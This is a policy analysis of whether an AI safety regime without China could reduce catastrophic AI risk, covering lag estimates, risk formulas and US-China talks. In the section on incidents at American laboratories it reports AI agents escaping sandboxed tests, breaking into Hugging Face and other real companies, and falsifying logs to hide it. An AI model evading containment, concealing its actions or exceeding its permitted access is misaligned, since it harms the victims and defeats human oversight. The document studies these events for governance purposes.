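# Whether an AI safety regime without China could contain catastrophic risk

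## The claim that a regime without China would be futile

An AI safety regime would be a set of binding international rules on how companies and governments develop the most capable AI systems. States that accept the rules, and the developers under their jurisdiction, would be members, and everyone else would be outsiders. No such regime exists as of December 2026. Calls for restraint grew in autumn 2026, and a common reply was that China, which has the strongest developers outside the United States, would stay out and build the dangerous systems anyway. If that is right, a government that joins would give up its advantage and gain almost no safety.

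A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Developers train such a model by running huge numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute is the processing power needed to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the weights, anyone can download, run and modify.

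The debate is mostly about two kinds of catastrophe. In misuse, people use AI to do enormous harm, for example with cyber or biological weapons. In loss of control, an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop it. A mild precursor to loss of control occurred in the summer of 2026. According to VOA, the American state broadcaster, which cites Reuters, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

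### The premises

Set out in steps, the futility claim runs as follows.

1. China has developers who can build models at or near the frontier.
2. Those developers would carry on outside the rules.
3. What they built could cause the same catastrophe that members fear from their own models.
4. So restraint by members removes little of the risk, and it costs them their lead.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1 in outline. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* lists the main players as large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. It is less clear how much of their capability is their own. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up without American help. If so, premise 1 could be true today but become less true under a regime that cut off that help. Testing the premise means measuring how far behind Chinese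 developers are, then working out how much compute they could still get and what they learn from the leaders' models.

Premise 2 assumes that Beijing would not restrain its developers with its own rules, and that the regime would not change the speed of Chinese work. The evidence on the first assumption is Chinese law and what Chinese companies do under it. On the second, exclusion might push China to race harder. Companies, researchers and data centres might also leave member states for places without the rules, an effect known as leakage.

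Whether premise 3 holds depends on the catastrophe. A model that helps someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous whether it was developed in Hangzhou or San Francisco. But some catastrophes might require the most capable model in the world, which a developer half a year behind would not yet have. Access also matters, because anyone can use a Chinese model with open weights, including people inside member states.

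The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. Its first half also assumes that Chinese models would reach the dangerous level so soon after the members' models that the delay would have no value. Its second half assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese developers are fast partly because they follow American developers closely, slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones. Whether the conclusion holds depends on how much the Chinese lag changes when members slow down, how much outside capability a regime can tolerate, and what share of developers and compute its rules must bind.

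### Three meanings of "contain"

A regime could contain a catastrophic risk by preventing the catastrophe, delaying it, or limiting the damage once a dangerous capability exists. A regime without China could be futile for one of these purposes but not for another.

The claim that a regime without China would be futile is strongest when the goal is prevention, because members cannot guarantee that nobody ever builds the dangerous model while a capable outsider is free to continue. Even then, it does not automatically follow that the regime would remove little of the risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that members' projects carry a 10% chance of ending in a loss-of-control catastrophe and outsiders' projects an independent 5% chance, for a combined risk of 14.5%. A regime that made the members' projects safe and changed nothing else would cut the risk to 5%, a large reduction though not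 prevention. Someone who thinks any such project would almost certainly end in disaster would expect a much smaller reduction, since one remaining project would then be nearly as dangerous as ten.

Suppose that outsiders trail members by a fixed lag and keep their speed whatever the members do. If members slow down, the world's first dangerous model is delayed by the length of their slowdown or by the lag, whichever is shorter. With a lag of seven months, a four-month slowdown delays that model by four months, but a two-year slowdown delays it by only seven, because an outsider then builds it first. The futility claim is therefore false for any slowdown shorter than the lag, and true only of the extra months in a longer one. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the lag is fixed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the present lag at six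 to seven months and argues that it would be about twice as long if Chinese developers could not follow the American ones closely. If an excluded China raced, the lag would shorten.

Limiting damage depends on what people do with the time. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic, an American developer, built Claude Mythos. 80,000 Hours describes it as the first model to raise serious national security concerns and says a Chinese equivalent is expected within months. A regime without China could not stop the Chinese model from appearing, but it could affect who had the capability first and whether defenders repaired vulnerable software in the meantime. If an AI system is one that nobody can stop, it may be impossible to limit the damage afterwards, which would leave only prevention and delay.

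### Who holds what

Much of the autumn's argument was about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had started to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved, could do catastrophic damage. His worry was that a swarm able to take over the entire internet might be only 6 to 12 months away. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take the time they need to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

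1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
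3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The second step is in effect a regime without China, and Amodei himself set its limit. In a passage quoted at the start of Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he wrote that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". He argued that if they slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. This is the rule that the slowdown, s, should not exceed the lead, L. The rule is in tension with his hope, elsewhere in the essay, that slowing down might give safety research "even an extra year or two", because a lead of six or seven months is too short for that unless it grows.

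Amodei wants the American lead over China to grow. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" by withholding advanced chips from China, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports his belief that such measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. He was more guarded about the third step, an agreement with China. Kumari reports that he thinks any agreement must either come with strong verification or be narrow enough that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. He listed possible agreements ranging from bans on certain dangerous uses to limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He considered a broad limit on the overall pace much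 harder to reach, because the temptation to defect could be enormous.

Others reject any slowdown, most of them because they care more about keeping the lead over China than about preventing catastrophe. Kumari quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him and called slowing down "painful self-sabotage". Leavy thinks a country can win either by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours).

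Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made a version of this claim that is about safety. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as telling CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. On this view, the American lead protects the country, and a regime that gives it up makes the country less safe. The claim about attacks is too sweeping, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models. But anyone designing a partial regime should address the underlying concern that a defender with weaker models than the attacker's is at a serious disadvantage.

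People who want far more restraint than Amodei also doubt that a regime can leave China out. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The team argues that a single incautious project outside the treaty would "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states" if it reached extinction-level capabilities. It thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely fail, because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. MIRI nevertheless says that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker", but it expects the United States and China both to join early and then keep chips from everyone else. Its case for partial adoption therefore gives little support to a regime without China.

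Several writers think the United States could regulate without waiting for Beijing. ChinaTalk looked at two ways of slowing down. Restricting what developers may use, such as compute or AI's help with AI research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Requiring developers to hold new models back longer would probably preserve the lead, since Chinese developers would have fewer fresh models to learn from. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) also concludes that the United States has room to slow down, because it has about nine times China's AI compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* defends milder measures. It estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates ask for would change the race by perhaps 1–2%, and notes that most people who want a complete pause want a mutual one.

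These arguments bear on the second half of the conclusion, the loss of the lead. Even if they succeed completely, the first half can still hold. If America regulates itself and stays ahead, Chinese developers still reach the dangerous level some months later. The arguments also work better for modest restraint than for drastic restraint, so the futility claim is much more plausible against a halt of several years than against a rule that reduces the lead by 1%.

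Qian, a research scholar at the governance institute GovAI, reports that several people in Washington said they would be more comfortable with pacing if the United States were further ahead. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, people can use "get ahead first" to reject any proposal at any time. Qian also thinks some of the usual evidence for Chinese strength has little to do with frontier AI. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips needed to turn that power into compute.

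### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in 2024, as NDTV mentions, and began a new one in September 2026. According to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, which reports a Chinese commerce ministry briefing, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent held the new dialogue's first session in New York, as part of the trade talks. At the Washington summit that followed, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The dialogue exists "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither text limits what anyone may train or release.

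Even the channel needs more work before the two governments can share much through it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

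Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. It covers the use of AI in war but not the development of AI. Frudd collects remarks in which Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", while VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Washington had tightened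 its restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days before the meeting.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Press coverage up to early December does not appear to describe its outcome.

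## Which catastrophes a partial regime could prevent

The value of a regime without China depends first on which catastrophe its members fear. Some dangers disappear only if every country cooperates, others shrink a little with each country that does, and a few can be prevented by one capable country. Economists have worked out these differences for public goods. A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who paid nothing for it, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A stable climate is one, and protection from an AI catastrophe would be another.

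### Weakest links, sums and best shots

Suppose each country contributes some amount of protection. The protection everyone enjoys could be the sum of these contributions, the smallest of them, or the largest. In the table, which uses invented figures, two members start by contributing 9 and 5 units, and one outsider contributes 2. The members then form a regime and each adds 3 units, while the outsider still contributes 2.

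| Rule | Protection everyone gets | Before the regime | With the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 16 | 22 |
| Weakest link | the smallest x | 2 | 2 |
| Best shot | the largest x | 9 | 12 |

Only under the weakest-link rule do the members gain nothing from their effort.

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* uses these distinctions to explain why states supply some global public goods and neglect others. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a commentary in Resources, gives an example of each. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts, the disease would still exist. Climate protection depends on the sum of countries' efforts, because the atmosphere responds to total emissions. Deflecting an asteroid requires a single best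 effort, and one rich country would have enough reason to pay for it alone.

AI safety includes goods of all three kinds. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) treats common safety standards as a good that depends on combined effort and so needs broad participation. It classes basic safety and monitoring as a weakest-link problem in every jurisdiction where developers build or deploy AI, because unsafe work in one place could endanger everyone. Research breakthroughs are best-shot goods, because once somebody finds a reliable way to verify that a system is safe, others can adopt it.

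Barrett also has a category called mutual restraint, which more closely resembles a treaty on AI development. It covers goods that exist because countries refrain from doing something. The examples in his classification, reprinted by AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, include nuclear non-proliferation and bans on nuclear tests. Such agreements are hard to enforce because each country is tempted to break them, but the category does not show how much good incomplete restraint does. One more nuclear-armed state makes the world more dangerous, but the other countries' restraint still reduces the danger. Whether the same is true of AI depends on how each kind of catastrophe would come about.

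### Misuse and the least guarded model

A partial regime looks weakest against misuse, because an attacker needs only one model that will help and can choose any within reach. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, calls it "safety arbitrage" when malicious users seek out the least restrictive American or Chinese system. A few hundred dollars buys access to models that outperform nearly all human programmers. If American developers refuse to help with a cyberattack but an equally capable Chinese model complies, the American refusals protect nobody. Attackers have already used Chinese open-weight models. Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan from the Chinese side, thinks even American and Chinese rules together would be far from enough, because AI spreads more easily than any earlier strategic technology.

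Safety depends on the least guarded model among those capable enough for the attack. A model that cannot help anyone make a pathogen does not add to this risk, however loosely its developer guards it. A partial regime can therefore work while only its members have the dangerous capability, because their own safeguards then determine whether attackers can get it. That period is limited. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, expected in the summer of 2026 that a Chinese counterpart to Anthropic's Mythos would arrive by the end of the year or early in 2027. Once it did, protection would depend on defending against attacks.

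Some defences do not follow the weakest-link rule. Finding a flaw in widely used software and writing the repair is close to a best shot, because one capable laboratory can do it for the whole world. Installing the repair takes the combined effort of thousands of organisations, each protecting mainly itself, and can take far longer. Michael O'Hanlon, another participant in the exchange with Chan, suggests guarding against biological weapons by screening people who seek advanced tools for synthesising genetic material. Screening works whichever country's model the attacker consulted, but it still has a weakest link, because a single supplier that sells without checking would give attackers a way around it.

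Defenders also need access to the best models. Gallagher and colleagues report that Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai to investigate and repair the July break-in because it could not rely on an American one. A regime that kept strong models from both attackers and defenders would lose part of the advantage it was meant to preserve.

Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the same exchange, argues that the most serious risks tend to arise where networks of people operate under patchy law enforcement and poor laboratory oversight, and less often at the frontier of AI capability. If he is right, rules for frontier developers would miss a good part of the misuse problem even if every country, including China, adopted them.

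Partial protection against misuse is worth having because the world can usually recover and learn. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who set out the MIRI team's treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think humanity could probably survive even unprecedented cyber or biological attacks. An engineered pandemic could still kill a great many people without wiping out humanity, but a delay can save lives if defenders use the time.

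### Does loss of control need universal coverage?

Many people argue that rules to prevent loss of control must bind everyone, because an uncontrollable system in any country would be a disaster for all of them. Scher and colleagues write that an effective halt "must extend to all countries". Ryan (2026) reaches a similar view in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, which criticises an earlier proposal by Amodei for coordination among democracies and points out that a catastrophic failure of control would affect members and non-members alike.

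Which countries a regime must cover depends on where a failure could start, though Ryan is right about who would suffer. The smallpox virus could survive in any country, however poor. An AI system that could escape control and do catastrophic harm can emerge only where someone trains or runs it, and few places today have the chips and expertise to train one. Blomquist and colleagues accept that most of the risk may originate in a handful of countries, even though its consequences reach every country.

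Within that handful, the most capable developer is usually the first source of danger, because it trains a model at each new level of ability before anyone else and has nobody else's mistakes to learn from. A developer that follows some months later may have had a warning, but it could still be dangerous because it may be less careful.

The danger from a Chinese model that trails the American leader depends partly on what an uncontrolled system would need to cause a catastrophe. If a fixed level of ability is enough, a Chinese model that reaches that level seven months after an American one is just as dangerous when it arrives. If the system would have to overcome defenders who use better AI, the Chinese model is less dangerous than the leader's. The argument for a regime that covers every country is much stronger in the first case, but nobody has good evidence on which case applies to the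 systems people fear most.

It also depends on the aim being a very long halt. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until alignment, the task of making AI pursue the goals people intend, is solved, which they think could take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Under an agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates fall far short of decades. A regime that sought only to make the next few generations of models safer would not need to last so long.

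The claim that preventing loss of control always requires universal coverage is therefore too strong, because it holds only if the aim is to eliminate the risk. MIRI itself is more careful. It concedes that a pause without global coverage "cannot fully eliminate" the risk, which is compatible with reducing it a great deal.

### An example with two sources of risk

A simple formula shows how much a partial regime could achieve against loss of control. Let p_in be the probability that members' projects cause a catastrophe within some period, and p_out the probability that outsiders' projects do. If the two are independent, the world escapes only when both groups avoid disaster, so the total risk is

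P = 1 − (1 − p_in)(1 − p_out).

The probabilities in this table are invented. They show how the formula behaves and are not estimates of the actual danger.

| Situation | p_in | p_out | Total risk, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| Partial regime, outsiders unaffected | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Partial regime, outside risk doubles | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial regime at break-even | 5% | about 24% | 28% |
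| Universal regime | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |

Without any cooperation from outsiders, the partial regime nearly halves the risk and achieves about three quarters of the reduction that the universal one would. It would increase total risk only if exclusion pushed p_out above about 24%, the break-even level given by 0.95 × (1 − p_out) = 0.72. Exclusion would have to make outside projects more than twice as dangerous as before to cancel the benefit.

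Multiplying out the formula gives P = p_in + p_out − p_in × p_out. When both probabilities are small, the last term is negligible and the total is nearly the sum of the two. Loss of control then resembles climate change more than smallpox, because making any one source safer lowers the total risk, whatever the other sources do.

The regime helps much less when p_out is very high, because its benefit equals the fall in p_in multiplied by (1 − p_out). In the table, that is 15 points × 0.9, or 13.5 points. If outsiders had a 90% chance of causing catastrophe, the same improvement among members would lower the total risk by only 1.5 points, from 92% to 90.5%. In that case, the weakest link would determine almost all of the risk. A partial regime is therefore futile on these grounds only if outsiders would very probably cause catastrophe, or if exclusion would make them far more dangerous.

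Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with current methods would most likely be catastrophic. They add that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, but at that level of risk a partial halt would still be quite useful.

A regime reduces total risk less if it leaves out the most reckless developers, and a much smaller rise in outside risk can cancel the reduction. If the starting figures are swapped, so that members pose a 10% risk and outsiders 20%, the total is still 28%. Cutting the members' risk by the same three-quarters, to 2.5%, lowers the total only to 22%, and a rise in outside risk from 20% to about 26% would wipe out that gain.

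### What the formula leaves out

The two risks are probably not independent. If advanced AI is inherently hard to control, members and outsiders will both struggle, and if it is easy, both may succeed. In the extreme case, one underlying fact determines both outcomes, and the total risk is the larger of the two probabilities. With the figures in the table, the risk would then be 20% without a regime and 10% with a partial one. That is a smaller drop in percentage points than if the risks were independent, and the regime would break even at an outside risk of 20% instead of 24%. Correlation therefore weakens the case for a partial regime somewhat but does not overturn it.

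Timing matters more, and the formula ignores it. If a slowdown lasted longer than the members' lead, an outsider would be the first to reach a dangerous level, with all the risks of going first. In another invented case, a long halt might reduce p_in to 1% but raise p_out to 25%. The total would be about 26%, hardly better than no regime and much worse than the 14.5% under the milder rules. MIRI expects something like this under partial adoption, with the cautious slowing down while the reckless race ahead. It also expects a higher risk of war as members resort to harsher measures against outsiders. But the formula also leaves out a benefit of delay, since a catastrophe that comes five years later leaves five more years to prevent it.

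A leader might also be able to protect others, which would lower p_out. Its stronger AI could repair software before a rogue system attacked it, or detect such a system early. The leader could also share its safety methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

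Sharing an AI safety method often helps a rival catch up. Bucknall and colleagues mention training with human feedback, which makes models both safer and more useful. But a technique that reliably stopped a system from copying or improving itself without permission would be worth sharing if it revealed little else. Bessent's case for keeping the American lead depends on the leader using it for defence, whereas people who doubt that anyone can control the leader's own systems think a slowdown would remove the largest single source of danger.

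### Incidents at American laboratories

In the incidents of 2026, AI agents slipped out of control at American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all acknowledged that their models accessed real computer systems without authorisation during tests or research, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. A regime limited to the United States and its allies would cover all four.

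The Hugging Face attack was the most serious. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment without internet access. The agents turned an internal store of software packages into an unauthorised message board, coordinated there and found a way out. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) dates the first escape attempts to about 9 July and the intrusion to 11–13 July. It identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The agents also compromised a customer of the company Modal Labs. OpenAI noticed only after the intrusion had ended and the FBI had learned of it. OpenAI later attributed the attack to misaligned behaviour, meaning the agents pursued their goal in ways their developers never intended. Tom's Guide reports that by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models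 might have bypassed their security or affected their websites.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had breached three organisations, the earliest in April. In one case, a model took credentials and a database from a real company that it had mistaken for a fictional target. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the breach until Anthropic told them. At Meta, an outside testing firm, Irregular, mistakenly gave a model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service and altered that company's systems. Tom's Guide reports that Google also traced its case to a misconfigured test environment.

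These cases make it hard to argue that loss of control is mainly a foreign problem. They do not show that Chinese developers are safer, because American companies looked for such incidents and published what they found. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, told Gallagher and colleagues that nobody knows how widespread autonomous hacking by AI is. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, has also escaped from a test environment. The incidents support a p_in well above zero but cannot establish that it exceeds p_out.

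Some engineers think the incidents reveal little about catastrophic risk. In IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*, the company's experts note that researchers had told the models to attack and had reduced their normal safeguards, conditions unlike ordinary use. "This is not evil AI," one said. Three of the four companies had accidentally left a test connected to the internet. Anthropic found only a handful of breaches in 141,006 test runs, and its newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

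Much of this is fair. A break-in at a software company is very different from a system that nobody can stop, and agents that steal test answers have not shown that they want power or could keep it. The low count at Anthropic is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the models in those runs had no internet access. It would be more useful to know how often models with access attacked a real target, which can't be worked out from the total number of runs. OpenAI's case also counts against the reply, since its agents broke through the barriers meant to contain them.

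If small failures are a poor guide to the worst case, officials can't rely on them to predict which country it would start in. To estimate p_out, an official would need to know how capable Chinese models are and how soon they will reach the level at which American models became dangerous.

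## Measuring how far Chinese developers are behind

A developer's lag is how long ago the leader first reached the developer's current level of capability. If a Chinese model released in June performs like an American model released the previous December, its developer is six months behind. Estimates published in 2026 range from just over one month to nine months. They differ mostly because people chose different tests and compared different models.

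### From test scores to months

Evaluators start by testing many models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as programming problems, olympiad mathematics and simulated cyberattacks. Averaging the scores works badly because few models have taken every benchmark, and because good models all score close to 100% on easy ones, which hides the differences between them.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with both problems. From a record of which students answered which exam questions correctly, it estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. With AI, the models are the students. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used the simplest version to evaluate a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

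p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 10% chance to about 53%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a similar measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

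The last step converts the gap in ability into a lag in time. Suppose the leaders gain 15 index points a year and the best Chinese model is 5 points below them. The lag is 5 ÷ 15 of a year, or 4 months. If the leaders gained 25 points a year, the same 5 points would be a lag of 2.4 months, because they would have passed the Chinese model's level more recently. A gap can therefore grow in points while it stays the same or shrinks in months.

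Real progress comes in jumps, which makes the date harder to find. Suppose the best American model scored 150 until March and its successor scores 158. A Chinese model that scores 154 has no exact American match. Its lag is shortest if counted from the successor's release and longest if counted from the older model's release. Epoch's method gives the shorter lag because, for each day, it takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date on which the best American model was no more than one point ahead. CAISI instead draws a straight trend line through each country's record-setting models, which smooths out the jumps but can miss a sudden change of pace.

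The scores are also uncertain. Epoch scored DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from December 2025, at 144.6, with a range of 141.0 to 147.2. At 15 points a year, that range equals five months of progress, so a difference of a month or two between estimates may be due only to uncertainty in the scores.

### General capability

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek's model 800, roughly the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

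DeepSeek's own results made the lag look like two months. Both sets of results could be accurate, because DeepSeek had chosen different tests. On three mathematics competitions its model scored 96–97%, within a few points of GPT-5.5. The model did much worse on tests that DeepSeek's technical report had left out. It solved 46% of a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, against 79% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look weak.

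Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI's figures, which cover a longer period, show that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. In a separate comparison, Epoch found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. Nearly all leading Chinese models have had open weights, so this mostly compares the same Chinese and American developers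 over a more recent period. At a rate of 15 points a year, though, an 8-point gap would equal more than six months. The lag in months can be shorter because the leaders had recently made large jumps, so it doesn't prove that China had nearly caught up.

### Cyber capability

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically trained novices to ones that need a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 performed as well as the best American models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier.

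The 7-month figure comes from a longer test, a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. UK AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also warns that its results do not predict whether open models will soon match the much larger jump that American models made in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

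Tests of Kimi K3 gave an early indication of how far Chinese developers are behind. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July, and the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together within a week. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on two tests.

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any commands on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", is the company network that UK AISI had already used. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Each model had ten attempts.

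| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | about 76% |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network attack | not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder; the other figures are from the joint assessment. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but failed completely at the most damaging kind of exploit. It did get all the way through the simulated network once, so it can attack a small, badly defended company on its own once somebody gives it initial access and tells it to attack. Real networks can be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the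 target that was built in deliberately.

UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and did not convert them into months. They could run only some of their usual tests, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full capabilities. The public versions keep these safeguards, whereas Kimi K3 attempted everything the testers asked. For an attacker who needs a model that will comply, the gap might therefore be much smaller than the table suggests.

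### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 is behind depend on the index used. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, gave it 57 points on its Intelligence Index, comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, converted that score into a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. The same analyst estimated Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index from early results and got a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

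The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers are strong at both. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability, which seems fair. Moonshot's selection was even narrower. Of the 35 benchmarks it reported, 24 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cyber, biology or chemistry. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35. These results are good evidence about coding and office work, but little evidence about the abilities most relevant to a safety regime.

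Developers can also train a model on a test's questions once they are public, or on very similar ones. This need not be cheating, since coding problems with a clear right answer are useful training material, and a model that has practised thousands of them will improve more on coding tests than elsewhere. Private tests guard against this. Such training would explain DeepSeek's poor results on PortBench and the private puzzles, but the results could also mean that those tests measure something harder.

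A Chinese model can be further behind in general skills than in cyber skills, or the reverse. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind on cyber, where it matched Opus 4.6. A month later, Kimi K3 looked nearly level with the leaders on a general index but far behind them at writing exploits. The gap also varies between cyber tasks. According to the technology news site KrASIA, Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, was level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at turning them into exploits (54.4% against 78.0%).

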